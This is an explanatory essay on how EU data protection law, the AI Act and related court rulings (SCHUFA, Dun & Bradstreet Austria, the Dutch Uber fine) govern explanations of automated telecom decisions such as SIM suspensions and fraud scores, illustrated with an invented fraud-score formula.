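# Explaining automated network decisions under privacy and data protection law

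## Automated decisions in networks and the people they affect

An automated network decision is a choice that software makes while running a mobile or internet service, without a person considering the individual case. Some of these decisions concern radio signals and matter for a fraction of a second, while others cut off a customer's phone. Network operators leave a growing share of them to machine learning, which means programs that learn from examples or from trial and error.

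When an automated network decision affects an identifiable person, data protection law may require the operator to explain it. The main EU statute is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Under the GDPR, the *data subject* is the person whose data an organisation processes, here usually a subscriber, and the *controller* is the organisation that decides why and how to process the data and is responsible for doing so lawfully. An *explanation* is an account of how particular inputs led a model to a particular output. It can reveal information about the subscriber, other customers or the model, so an operator may owe a person an explanation that is risky to disclose.

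BEREC (2023), the body of EU telecom regulators, identified six areas for AI in the sector: network planning, predicting how radio signals travel, spectrum sharing, service quality together with traffic classification, threat detection, and fraud detection. In response to the draft, two associations of operators, GSMA and ETNO (2023), said these uses have a "fundamentally low risk nature". They have a good case for mast planning, but a much weaker one for fraud detection, which can end with a customer losing their number.

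### From radio cells to refused customers

A mobile network covers its territory with cells, each the area that one base station or antenna serves. As a phone moves, the network decides which cell should carry it and when to hand it over to the next. A poor choice can drop the user's call or briefly slow their connection, but nobody singled that user out.

Each cell also has limited radio capacity, so the network decides many times a second which phones may send and receive, and how much. *AI-Based KPI Prediction Methods in Future 6G Networks* (2026), a survey of models that forecast network performance, lists what a network can adjust: transmission power, scheduling weights (the priorities used to divide capacity), handover settings, routes, and the resources of a slice, a portion of the network an operator reserves for one kind of service. Capacity sharing relates more closely to an individual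 when priority depends on that person's tariff or past usage. *6G Needs Agents* (2026) groups traffic prioritisation with lawful interception and emergency calls as things an operator must be able to defend legally.

Much of the research on these radio decisions assumes Open RAN. The radio access network, or RAN, is the part of a mobile network between the phone and the operator's central systems. Open RAN splits it into software components with open interfaces, so that different suppliers can provide them. More than 200 companies developed the design through the O-RAN Alliance, according to *Explainable AI in 6G O-RAN* (Brik, Chergui and colleagues, 2023). It adds two pieces of control software. One hosts applications called xApps, which respond to base station measurements in less than a second, and the other hosts rApps, which set longer-term policy. Their tasks include handover, scheduling,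 power control and admission control, which determines whether a new connection may enter a busy cell. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (Lu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) points out that several independently written applications may act on the same resources and conflict. The treatment of a single phone can then result from programs written by different companies, none of which has the full explanation.

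Traffic classification sorts a subscriber's network flows by type so that the operator can treat a video call differently from a software update. A flow is the series of packets sent in one exchange between two endpoints, for instance a phone and a video server. Because encryption usually hides the content, operators classify flows by outward features such as packet sizes and timing. Each label describes a flow, but there is often a person at one end of it, and a month of labels gives a fair picture of how that person spends their evenings.

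An intrusion detection system also works on flows, deciding whether each one looks like an attack. In *Trustworthy, Explainable, and Sustainable Decentralized Intelligence for 6G Networks*, Perin, Rossi and colleagues (2026) describe such systems as running continuously at the edge of the network with minimal human oversight. They note that if the output is just a verdict, the only possible response is to block or allow the flow. A false alarm therefore directly affects whoever was using the connection.

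Automated decisions about SIM fraud affect individual customers. Operators have long tried to detect SIM boxes, devices that take international calls arriving over the internet and feed them into a mobile network through ordinary SIM cards. *Bypass Fraud Detection* (2017) describes the typical pattern as many outgoing calls, few incoming ones and a very large number of different numbers called. Fraudsters have learned to give each SIM its own fixed list of numbers, so the variety of numbers called no longer exposes them. The paper also warns that fraudsters read published research on detection. An operator that has to tell a suspended customer what triggered the suspension may therefore help fraudsters avoid detection.

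The classifiers are fairly ordinary. Hegde and Shah (2026), in *An Efficient Machine Learning-based Framework for Detection and Prevention of Frauds*, used 101,174 customer records with 17 attributes each, of which 8,830, just under 9 per cent, were fraud cases. The most effective model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. To balance the data, they used SMOTE, a technique that generates additional examples of the rarer class, in this case fraud. The model therefore learned to recognise fraud partly from synthetic records that did not belong to real customers.

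Such operations can affect millions of phone lines, as in India. In July 2026 the government reported that ASTR, an AI tool of its telecom department, had identified 8.8 million suspicious connections, according to Prokerala's *Govt disconnects over 88 lakh suspicious mobile connections to tackle cyber frauds* (2026) (a lakh is 100,000). The lines were disconnected after they failed reverification, so the tool selected which lines to check but did not disconnect them on its own. Another 5.09 million disconnections followed from 1.118 million reports by the public. If each report concerned one number, most of those lines had not been reported. The department analyses reports together rather than acting on single ones.

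Automated decisions affect people most directly when they determine whether someone may have a connection. An individual in India may hold nine mobile connections across all operators, or six in some regions. The Department of Telecommunications' *Instructions for reverification of existing mobile connections* (2026) oblige operators, from 24 August 2026, to identify applicants who have already reached the limit. A government platform groups the connections that appear to belong to one person, on a "best-effort basis", and supplies a photograph of everyone at the limit. Operators download the photographs daily, compare them with applicants by whatever means they choose, and refuse anyone who matches, telling them they already have the maximum. Until 30 November an operator could run the comparison a day late, but then it had to suspend the surplus connection at once. The reason given is clear,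 but it does not help applicants find out whether the platform grouped the right records or whether the photograph shows them.

In Austria, a mobile operator refused someone a contract because of an automated credit score. The dispute reached the EU's Court of Justice as *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, and the ruling of 27 February 2025 concerns what the person may learn about such a score. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) presents the ruling alongside the relevant articles of the GDPR.

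### The data, and why much of it is personal

Most of these decisions draw on records that an operator already holds. A call record contains the numbers at both ends, the time, the length and usually the cell, so a series of them roughly shows where somebody has been. Every connection also includes identifiers, the IMEI for the handset and the IMSI for the subscription. Payment history comes from billing.

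The GDPR defines personal data as information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person, and its examples of identifiers include identification numbers, location data and online identifiers. Sandeepa, Siniarski and colleagues (2022) apply this definition to mobile networks of the fifth generation and beyond in *A Survey on Privacy of Personal and Non-Personal Data in B5G/6G Networks*. They note that the IMSI is permanent and unique and can be used to track a subscriber, which is why phones normally send a temporary substitute over the air. The operator can still link the substitute to the subscriber's account.

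3GPP, the organisation that writes the mobile standards, goes a little further in its draft text for 6G. In *Pseudo-CR on End Of Drafting AI tables for approval* (2026), personal data include anything that can distinguish one subscriber from others, so a row in a fraud database can qualify even if it contains no name. Under the same draft, 6G networks would predict a device's behaviour from its history and movements, subject to the subscriber's permission.

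The total load on a cell is not normally personal data. But Sandeepa and colleagues doubt that the line between personal and non-personal data will last, because anonymous records can become identifiable once somebody obtains additional information or an easier way to match them. The load on a remote cell at four in the morning may well come from one household. Decisions that do not single anybody out can also use personal data. Sandeepa and colleagues give the example of dynamic spectrum sharing, which may require the user's location.

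### Classifiers, learned controllers and reasons

A *classifier* sorts inputs into classes such as "fraud" and "not fraud", typically by computing a score and comparing it with a threshold. It learns from labelled examples, and the labels should be treated with some caution. *Beyond Sparse Supervision* (2026) uses about eleven months of account data from one telecom company. The fraud labels came from the company's existing risk-control system and from manual checks, so a classifier trained on them learns partly to repeat the old system's judgments. The paper's method also treats accounts as points in a graph and searches for suspicious clusters, for example of newly registered accounts, in which no single feature is enough to confirm fraud. A customer is then flagged partly because of other customers' accounts.

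The other type is a network controller that learns by *reinforcement learning*. (The GDPR uses "controller" for an organisation, so this section calls the software a "network controller".) For example, an xApp might steer phones between cells. At each step it receives measurements such as load and signal strength, chooses an action such as moving a phone, and then receives a number called the reward. Its designers define the reward, perhaps as total data delivered minus a penalty for dropped calls, and over many rounds the xApp adjusts itself to collect more of it. As Lu and colleagues explain, this method needs no label for the best action in each situation, and it can optimise for delayed and cumulative results. These features attract engineers but make the decisions hard to question, because nobody recorded what the right treatment of a given phone would have been, and the network controller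 may have moved that phone to benefit other phones some seconds later.

In both types the computation often runs through a deep neural network. Each unit multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds the results, applies a nonlinear function to the sum and passes the output to the next layer. *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (2026) attributes the opacity of these networks to their high dimension and their nonlinearity. High dimension means that there are too many numbers for each to stand for something a person would recognise. Nonlinearity means that the effect of one input depends on the others, so a handset change, for example, may have no fixed effect on the decision. An operator could print out every weight as a complete and exact description of the model, but the printout would not include a reason for suspending a particular customer.

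Perin and colleagues distinguish interpretable models, such as a small decision tree or a linear formula, whose logic a person can read directly, from opaque ones, which need a separate explanation. *LLM-Powered Agentic AI for 5G/6G Networks* (2026) calls black-box AI incompatible with the accountability requirements of working networks. This seems too strong, if only because the remedy it proposes is largely SHAP and LIME, methods that estimate each input's influence without changing the black-box model.

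### A suspended SIM

An invented case is easier to follow than a real network. Suppose an operator gives every SIM card a fraud score:

score = 0.02 × calls per day + 0.4 × share of calls to new numbers + 0.1 × handset changes in a month

The system suspends the SIM if the score is 0.8 or higher, and no employee reviews the case first. The table shows the score calculation for an average subscriber and for one whose SIM the system suspends.

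| Input | Average subscriber | Suspended subscriber |
|---|---|---|
| Calls per day | 0.02 × 5 = 0.1 | 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 |
| Share of calls to new numbers | 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1 | 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3 |
| Handset changes | 0.1 × 0 = 0 | 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 |
| Score | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The inputs resemble those in the literature on SIM boxes, and all of them are personal data because they come from one subscriber's call records and device identifiers. They do not prove fraud, since a courier who calls strangers all day, breaks a phone, borrows one and then buys a replacement would also score 0.9. The formula is useful here because it is far simpler than a random forest or a neural network, so anyone can check an explanation of the suspension against it.

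### Who asks for explanations

Sandeepa and colleagues set out seven privacy goals for personal data in future networks, including protection at the moment of collection, guaranteed erasure and explanations of AI actions. They argue that users have the right to question decisions by AI that handles their personal data, so the responsible organisation should explain how its AI reached a decision and on what assumptions. Under another goal, which deals with privacy in AI training and processing, they name attacks that exploit explanations to copy a model. The survey does not work out how its call for explanations fits with this threat.

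Perin, Sandeepa and colleagues repeated the demand in September 2026, calling the ability to understand and trust AI's decisions "essential" as AI becomes a core part of 6G. Their reasons have more to do with running the network. Explanations help operators catch a model's errors early, and the group would like xApps to use them directly as machine-readable signals. *Applications of Explainable AI for 6G* (Wang, Qureshi and colleagues, 2021) had already named three human audiences. A service provider wants the root cause of a wrong decision, a legal auditor wants to know whether private attributes such as race or nationality drove it, and an end-user without technical training needs a plain-language explanation. The courier belongs to the last group, and a list of numbers that suits an xApp would be little help in getting the SIM back.

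The 2022 formulation is also very broad. Networks use personal data when they hand a phone from one cell to the next, so if people could question every decision that involves such data, operators would have to explain events that happen constantly and that hardly anybody notices. The GDPR's special rules on automated decisions cover only those made without meaningful human involvement that have a legal or similarly significant effect on the person.

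## Which network decisions give a person a right to an explanation

Software decides when a phone moves to another cell (a handover), and in the invented example it also decides to suspend the courier's SIM. The GDPR's special rules on automated decisions almost certainly cover the suspension but not the handover. The test is in Article 22(1) of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016), which gives a data subject the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way.

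The right to an explanation largely depends on whether Article 22(1) covers the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles a person who asks to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions under Article 22, and Articles 13 and 14 require the controller to provide it without being asked. These provisions apply "at least in those cases", so a controller may explain other decisions too, but the firm duty covers only decisions under Article 22(1). Someone whose case falls outside it can still ask for a copy of their personal data, but has much weaker grounds for demanding an account of how a model used that data.

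### A decision

The GDPR does not define "decision", but the Court of Justice interpreted the word in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency in the case. A lender had refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held and to erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and broadly described its methods, but withheld the inputs and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

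If the Court had accepted that SCHUFA decided nothing, OQ could not have obtained an explanation from anybody. SCHUFA would not have owed her one, and a lender generally does not know how the agency calculates a score. The Court therefore held that producing a score is a decision when the score plays a determining role in what another firm does. It relied on the German court's finding that banks refuse the loan in almost all cases where the score is too low. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* explains that the German court still had to establish whether the score had determined the outcome for OQ.

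Suppose the operator in the SIM example bought its fraud scores from a specialist company and suspended every SIM that scored 0.8 or above. Under SCHUFA, the specialist's calculation of the courier's 0.9 would be a decision, and the specialist would owe the courier an explanation. If the operator's staff disregarded a third of the high scores, the specialist could argue that its scores did not determine the suspensions. The judgment sets no percentage, so the answer is unclear for a wide range of cases between "almost all" and "sometimes".

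### Solely automated

SCHUFA doesn't help much with this condition, because nobody disputed that the agency's software produced the score. The Dutch data protection authority's case against Uber, the ride-hailing company, is a better test. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, between 2018 and 2022 Uber's systems temporarily blocked drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud or because of low customer ratings, and blocked them permanently if the ratings stayed low. A French human rights group took the complaints of 171 drivers to the CNIL, the French data protection authority. The Dutch authority handled the case because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

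In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000. It found that Uber had breached the prohibition in Article 22 and had told drivers too little about the automated decisions, contrary to Article 13. The CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) attributes the Article 22 finding to a "complete absence of human intervention". The authority says Uber has since stopped the practices. Uber has appealed, and there was no final court ruling as of 8 October 2026.

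The two sides disagree about some of the facts. Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, reported for Reuters that Uber suspended drivers for fraud when its systems concluded that they had made detours to inflate a fare or accepted trips without intending to complete them. Uber says that its policies include human review and that it never automated permanent deactivations. It also calls the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. Uber reportedly said that the temporary fraud suspensions were usually brief. These suspensions are the part of the case closest to a suspended SIM, and an appeal court could well uphold that part even if it accepts Uber's account of the permanent deactivations.

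A decision can still count as automated when an employee takes part in it. *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, an article on the marketing news site PPC Land, describes draft guidance that the Dutch authority published in March 2025. Under the draft, a reviewer must have real authority to overrule the algorithm and must use that authority when the case calls for it. An employee who confirms every SIM on a daily list of those scoring above 0.8 would fail this test. An employee who calls the courier, hears about the broken phone and removes the SIM from the list would probably pass.

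The timing of human review also matters. Monique Verdier, the Dutch authority's deputy chair, said the Uber decisions should have been "looked at first by a human being". If an operator suspends a SIM immediately and offers a review the next day, the suspension is still solely automated. The review is one of the safeguards that Article 22(3) requires, but it comes after the decision.

### A legal or similarly significant effect

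A decision has a legal effect if it changes a person's rights or obligations, for example by ending a contract. Article 22 covers decisions such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human involvement, according to recital 71 in the GDPR's preamble. In SCHUFA the Court did not need to decide whether a refused loan had legal effects, because the refusal "at the very least" affected the applicant significantly. The Uber drivers were significantly affected because they lost income while their accounts were blocked.

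A suspended SIM stops a subscriber's calls, mobile data and the text messages that many banks send to confirm a login, even if it does not cost them their income. A courier also loses contact with customers. The Dutch authority treated temporary blocks as significant despite Uber's argument that its suspensions were brief, although the appeal may test this. An operator might make the same argument, which would be stronger for a suspension of ten minutes than for one that lasts until the subscriber reaches a call centre.

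### What the exceptions change

The Court held in SCHUFA that Article 22(1) is a prohibition in principle, so an operator can break it even if no customer objects. Article 22(2) allows a solely automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented.

An operator suspending SIMs would probably rely on the contract. But necessity is a strict requirement, and an operator that could have a person check each case within an hour would have trouble showing that it had to leave the decision to software. Authorisation by law may suit fraud control better, since Recital 71 mentions laws that allow automated decisions to monitor fraud or to keep a controller's service secure and reliable. The Court added that such a law must itself provide safeguards, including human intervention and a way to challenge the decision.

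These exceptions make the decision lawful, but the courier still has a right to an explanation under Article 15(1)(h). If no exception applies, the courier can demand an explanation and also complain that the operator should never have left the decision to software.

### Seven decisions in order of consequence

The following table applies the conditions to typical network decisions, on the assumption that software makes each of them without review.

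| Decision | Effect on the person | Does Article 22(1) apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Handing a phone to another cell | Seconds of poor signal at worst | No |
| Slowing a class of traffic, such as video | Lower quality for everyone using it | No, with rare exceptions |
| Giving or refusing a priority slice | Depends on what the person uses it for | Usually not, disputed at the margin |
| Quarantining a home connection after an intrusion alert | From a nuisance to days without work | Disputed |
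| Labelling a business's calls as spam | Unanswered calls, lost customers | Not for companies, disputed for sole traders |
| Suspending a SIM | Loss of calls, data and login codes | Yes, unless very brief |
| Refusing a contract | No service from that operator | Yes |

Legal authority for a right to an explanation is firmest when a contract is refused. Recital 71 gives a credit example, and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* concerned a mobile contract in Austria. In *Right to explanation*, Radtke reads that ruling as confirming such a right under the GDPR. For other network decisions, the answers are inferred from cases about loans and earnings.

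Slowing a whole class of traffic falls outside Article 22 of the GDPR because the operator is not judging anyone in particular, though net neutrality rules limit the practice separately. It would be different if a model flagged one subscriber as reselling their connection and the operator slowed that line for months. With priority slices, the operator has hardly made a decision about a subscriber if priority comes with the tariff they chose. But an operator that uses a model to predict which customers are least likely to leave, and gives them the lowest priority in busy cells, is profiling individuals, which the GDPR defines as automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects. The effect may still be too small for Article 22 to apply, except for someone whose medical alarm depends on the connection.

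Quarantine is the hardest case because its significance depends on facts the operator's software does not have. A six-hour block can mean a missed evening of television for one household and a lost day's pay for another. Judging each case by its actual effect is fair to the person, but the operator then learns only afterwards whether it owed an explanation. Judging by the typical effect of such a block gives the operator a workable rule but may exclude the person who suffered most. An operator that wants to be safe would treat any quarantine lasting more than a few hours as giving a right to an explanation.

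Whether a spam label gives a caller a right to an explanation depends partly on who the caller is and who makes the decision. Data protection law protects natural persons, so a limited company whose calls go unanswered has no right under Article 22, while a plumber trading under her own name probably has one if the other conditions hold. If the network blocks her calls, the operator has made the decision. If it displays a warning, the people she calls decide whether to answer. A warning resembles the score in SCHUFA, except that thousands of private individuals act on it instead of a bank, and it is unclear whether a court would extend the ruling to spam warnings.

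### Indian face matching under the same test

ASTR, the Indian telecom department's tool, uses facial recognition to flag suspicious connections, which are cut off if they fail reverification. India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 has no counterpart to Article 22 of the GDPR, so these subscribers cannot rely on a similar right. Their situation is still a good test of the European rule, because flagging and disconnection are separate steps.

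ASTR only selects people who must prove their identity again, and anyone who does so keeps the line, so it arguably decides nothing. OQ had no comparable chance to rescue her loan application. But a subscriber who is abroad or misses the message loses the line without anybody considering the case, and for that person the flag has determined the outcome. Under the SCHUFA test, the answer would depend on what usually happens after a flag. The flag looks like a decision if nearly all flagged lines end up disconnected, and like a preliminary step if most subscribers pass the check.

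The photograph checks that Indian operators have had to run since August 2026 are easier to classify. If software matches an applicant's face with someone who already holds the maximum number of connections, and the operator refuses the application on that basis, the refusal meets all the conditions of Article 22(1). An operator in the EU would also have to comply with Article 22(4), which bars automated decisions based on biometric data that identify a person, unless the person has explicitly consented or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest.

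### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains a separate right to an explanation. Under Article 86, as reproduced in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the right arises when a deployer (the organisation using an AI system) bases a decision on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The decision need not be solely automated, so the right could apply when a shop employee turns a customer away after considering an AI credit score.

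Article 86 applies to the systems in Annex III except those in point 2. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* describes point 2 as covering AI used as a safety component of critical digital infrastructure, roads or utilities such as water and electricity. The exception therefore removes the Annex III entry that most obviously concerns networks. For instance, a system that shuts down overheating equipment in an exchange could be high-risk without giving anyone a right to an explanation.

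In July 2026 the EU narrowed the definition of a safety component. Recital 7 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, excludes systems that solely serve purposes such as performance optimisation or service efficiency. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems whose failure would endanger people's health and safety still qualify. The change narrows the exception for systems under point 2 of Annex III but does not widen the right to an explanation, because a traffic optimiser that no longer fits point 2 is no longer in Annex III, so Article 86 still does not apply to it.

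This leaves only a few network decisions that might qualify. Point 5 of Annex III includes systems that assess creditworthiness, so a contract refused on an AI credit score qualifies. Point 1 includes remote biometric identification, which might cover a European version of ASTR. Neither point covers fraud scoring of SIM cards. The heading of point 5 refers to essential private services, but the specific uses listed under it do not include access to a phone line, so the courier has to rely on the GDPR.

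Even for credit scores, Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right (Article 86(3)). Radtke argues that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR already provides most of it, and that Article 86 mainly adds information about the AI system's role in the procedure. He sees hardly any difference in scope between the two provisions. This seems to give too little weight to the word "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR. If an employee actually weighs the score before refusing the contract, Article 22 no longer applies to the refusal, and SCHUFA may not apply to the score either, so Article 86 is more useful in such cases.

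### Whether Article 86 moved to December 2027

Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, although the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed most obligations for high-risk systems in Annex III from that date to 2 December 2027. The delay applies to Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. Holistic AI's *Article 113* sets out the amended timetable, under which provisions apply from 2 August 2026 unless they have a date of their own, and Article 86 does not have one.

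Article 86 may have little to apply to before December 2027. It concerns only high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms. Under the amended Article 111(2), if a high-risk system is put into service before the postponed rules start to apply, the Act applies to its operators only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. Read literally, a telecom company that introduced a credit model in 2025 and never significantly changed its design could avoid Article 86 indefinitely.

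The literal reading of Article 111(2) seems stronger, since it refers to the Act as a whole and makes no exception for Article 86. The opposing argument is that lawmakers could easily have postponed Article 86 as well and chose not to, which suggests they wanted people to have the right from August 2026. The Commission's draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems date from May 2026, and the final version is not due until August 2027.

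### Proposals to rewrite Article 22

The Commission published a separate Digital Omnibus proposal in November 2025 that would amend the GDPR. According to PPC Land, it would change Article 22 from an individual's right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. The proposal would also make clear that a controller may decide by software alone even if a person could have made the decision.

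The change of form matters less than it appears to, because the Court already treats Article 22 as a prohibition with exceptions. The clarification about human alternatives would have more practical effect. An operator could show that an automated decision was necessary for a contract even if an employee could have reviewed the courier's case. PPC Land suggests that the Uber case would have looked different under the proposed text. That may be true of the prohibition, but Uber would still have had to show that automatically blocking drivers was necessary for its contracts with them. The finding that it told drivers too little rests on Article 13 instead.

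The member states agreed their own position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that they want to keep the GDPR's definition of personal data, which the Commission had proposed to narrow, and to add safeguards for using sensitive data in AI training. The changes she describes do not include Article 22, but that alone does not show whether the member states accepted, altered or dropped the Commission's wording. Negotiations between the institutions could not begin until the European Parliament settled its position, which it had not done by 22 October, so the existing Article 22 still applied.

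### The United Kingdom and California

The UK has already replaced Article 22 of its version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, according to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*. The new articles, introduced by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, generally permit significant decisions based solely on automated processing, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. The controller must tell people about such decisions and let them put their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved. A British operator could thus use software to suspend the courier's SIM without first having to find an exception, but would still have to give the courier information and a review.

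California's privacy regulations on automated decision-making, which businesses must comply with from 1 January 2027, are narrower in a different way, because they cover only decisions about financial and lending services, housing, education, employment and healthcare. They also concern technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, and they give consumers a notice before use, a qualified right to opt out and a right to ask how the technology reached a decision about them. Phone service is not covered, so the suspended courier has no claim under these rules. A customer refused a handset on instalments may have one, because the regulations treat instalment plans as a financial service.

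## What the law requires an explanation to contain

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR requires "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, which could be read to mean anything from one sentence in a letter to a printout of source code. The Court of Justice did not fully explain the requirement until its ruling of 27 February 2025 in *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), almost seven years after the GDPR began to apply.

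The Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract for €10 a month after Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company, automatically assessed her credit standing as insufficient. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, reports that an Austrian court ruled, with final effect, that the company had infringed the GDPR, at the very least because it had not properly explained why it could not provide information about the assessment. CK, who had received information suggesting that her credit was good, tried to enforce the ruling, but the enforcement court did not know what the company had to tell her.

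### The procedure and principles actually applied

The controller must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using a person's data to reach a specific result, according to the judgment as quoted by the privacy blog datenschutz-notizen. The person must be able to understand which of their personal data the controller used and how. The explanation must also be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible, as Article 12 of the GDPR already requires of what controllers tell people about their data.

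For the courier with the suspended SIM, "which data" means the courier's own figures for calls per day, share of calls to new numbers and handset changes. If the operator mentions only "usage data", the courier cannot spot a mistake, such as a borrowed phone that the system counted twice. To explain "how", the operator must at least say that making many calls raises the score, and roughly how much the number of calls matters compared with the other inputs. The word "actually" means that the explanation must describe the calculation that ran on this SIM, so an operator that replaced its fraud model in March cannot explain a January suspension by describing the new model.

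The Court derived these requirements from the explanation's purpose. Article 22(3) lets people express their point of view and contest the decision, which they can hardly do without knowing what it was based on. That purpose also helps in judging borderline notices. A good notice would let the courier reply that both handset changes came from a single broken phone.

### Why the algorithm is not an explanation

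According to the case-law digest Data Protection Hub, a main point of the ruling is that a controller does not meet its duty by handing over a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, or by describing every step of the process. For example, an operator that detects fraud with a random forest could send the courier five hundred decision trees, and the courier would still not know whether the calls or the handsets had mattered more.

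The ruling did not entitle CK to the formula, but Dun & Bradstreet could not refuse to explain its method on the grounds that it was too complicated. EU data protection regulators had similarly told controllers in their 2018 guidelines to find simple ways of conveying the criteria behind a decision.

How the ruling applies to a very simple model is less clear. The SIM formula has only three terms, so a letter that printed it with each input named and the courier's numbers filled in would probably be easier to follow than several paragraphs of prose. The Court objected to explanations that people cannot understand, so this letter might well be acceptable, but the bare line "0.02a + 0.4b + 0.1c ≥ 0.8" would not be.

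The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. With the other inputs unchanged, 14 calls a day would have lowered the courier's score from 0.9 to 0.78, below the threshold, and kept the SIM active. Sending 40 per cent of the calls to new numbers (0.76) or keeping the same handset all month (0.7) would also have kept it active. One handset change instead of two would not have helped, because the score would have been exactly 0.8.

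Such comparisons show how heavily each input counts without any algebra, which is presumably why the Court liked them. They can also point the courier to the handset changes, which a repair receipt can explain. But the operator chooses which comparisons to mention. If it says only that 14 calls a day would have saved the SIM, the statement is true but nearly useless, since a courier cannot work with 14 calls a day and would not learn that the handset changes mattered. The Court did not require such comparisons, so a controller may convey the same understanding in another way.

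### Secrets and other people's data

Dun & Bradstreet had relied on trade secrecy, and Austria's data protection act generally excluded access where it would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow national law to decide the question in advance. A controller that believes the information contains trade secrets, or protected data about third parties, must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which then balances the interests and determines how much the person may see.

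In the SIM example, an authority might let the operator withhold the exact threshold of 0.8 but require it to name and rank the three inputs. Other people's data are harder to handle when a model looks for clusters of suspicious accounts. "Your SIM was in the same handset as two cards we suspended last week" is a good explanation, but it also tells the courier something about whoever held those cards. The authority could allow a vaguer version, such as that the handset had a link to suspected fraud.

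The procedure stops a company from deciding alone what it can keep secret, but it takes time. The Court's wording requires the controller to hand over the material itself. In practice an operator can refuse, and the authority may learn of the refusal only when the customer complains. The courier needs a working phone this week, so even a weak secrecy claim may help the operator by causing delay.

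### The German SCHUFA judgments

On 21 October 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied the ruling to credit scores in four cases, I ZR 227/25 to I ZR 230/25. Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, describes the legal reasoning as almost word for word the same in all four. Schebitz (2026), in *SCHUFA-Auskunft*, explains that SCHUFA had already told the claimants which data it held and which scores it had sent to its clients over the previous twelve months. Its tables also contained a rating level, the probability that the person would meet their obligations, and a risk rating for each type of data, such as past payment defaults, credit activity in the last year and the length of the person's credit history.

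The tables were full of numbers but made little sense to the people who received them. For example, *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026), a lawyer's account of the lead case, reports that the claimant's probability of meeting his obligations varied between 2.13 and 22.43 per cent in scores for the same bank, and that SCHUFA did not explain the difference.

The Federal Court considered such a letter insufficient when the score amounts to an automated decision under Article 22. Listing the data types with marks between "++" and "–" is not enough. SCHUFA must explain the criteria behind those marks and how it weighs the data types against each other. It must also address obvious questions, such as why scores for the same bank differ widely. Like the Court of Justice, the Federal Court did not require the formula or a description of each calculation.

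Rating and weighting are separate pieces of information, and the SIM example has both. The operator rates the courier's number of calls as suspicious because it is four times the average. The weighting makes that number add more to the score than either of the other two inputs. A notice containing only "calls per day: high risk" would omit the weighting and the reason for the rating.

SCHUFA argued that explaining the weighting would reveal a protected algorithm. The Federal Court rejected this as too general and added that even a genuine trade secret is not absolutely protected, because a court or supervisory authority must balance the interests. The general objection is also weak because the customer is not entitled to the algorithm, so a company that wants to withhold an explanation has to identify the particular statement that would reveal a secret. SCHUFA may still try to do that for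 individual details.

### Why SCHUFA won its appeals

SCHUFA's appeals still succeeded. The Higher Regional Court in Dresden had ordered SCHUFA to give more information and had held that it didn't matter whether the scores had actually harmed the claimants. The Federal Court disagreed. As Pfitzer explains, a score significantly affects someone only if a third party relies on it decisively when entering into, performing or ending a contract. The Dresden court must now examine whether this was the case for each score.

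SCHUFA says that it calculates the "base score", 20.22 per cent in the lead case, only to inform the person concerned and never sends it to anyone else. If that is correct, the claimant has no right to an explanation of that score under Article 15(1)(h). By the same logic, an operator that calculates fraud scores for all its subscribers would not have to give such an explanation to a subscriber who scored 0.75 but whose SIM still works.

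The Federal Court also found two parts of the Dresden order too vague to enforce. One required SCHUFA to disclose the criteria that influenced the score "most strongly", and the other required it to explain the score's *Aussagekraft*, roughly its informative value. The claimants may reword their requests, but this may not help much with the second, because the Federal Court held that the GDPR gives no right to information about a model's scientific soundness.

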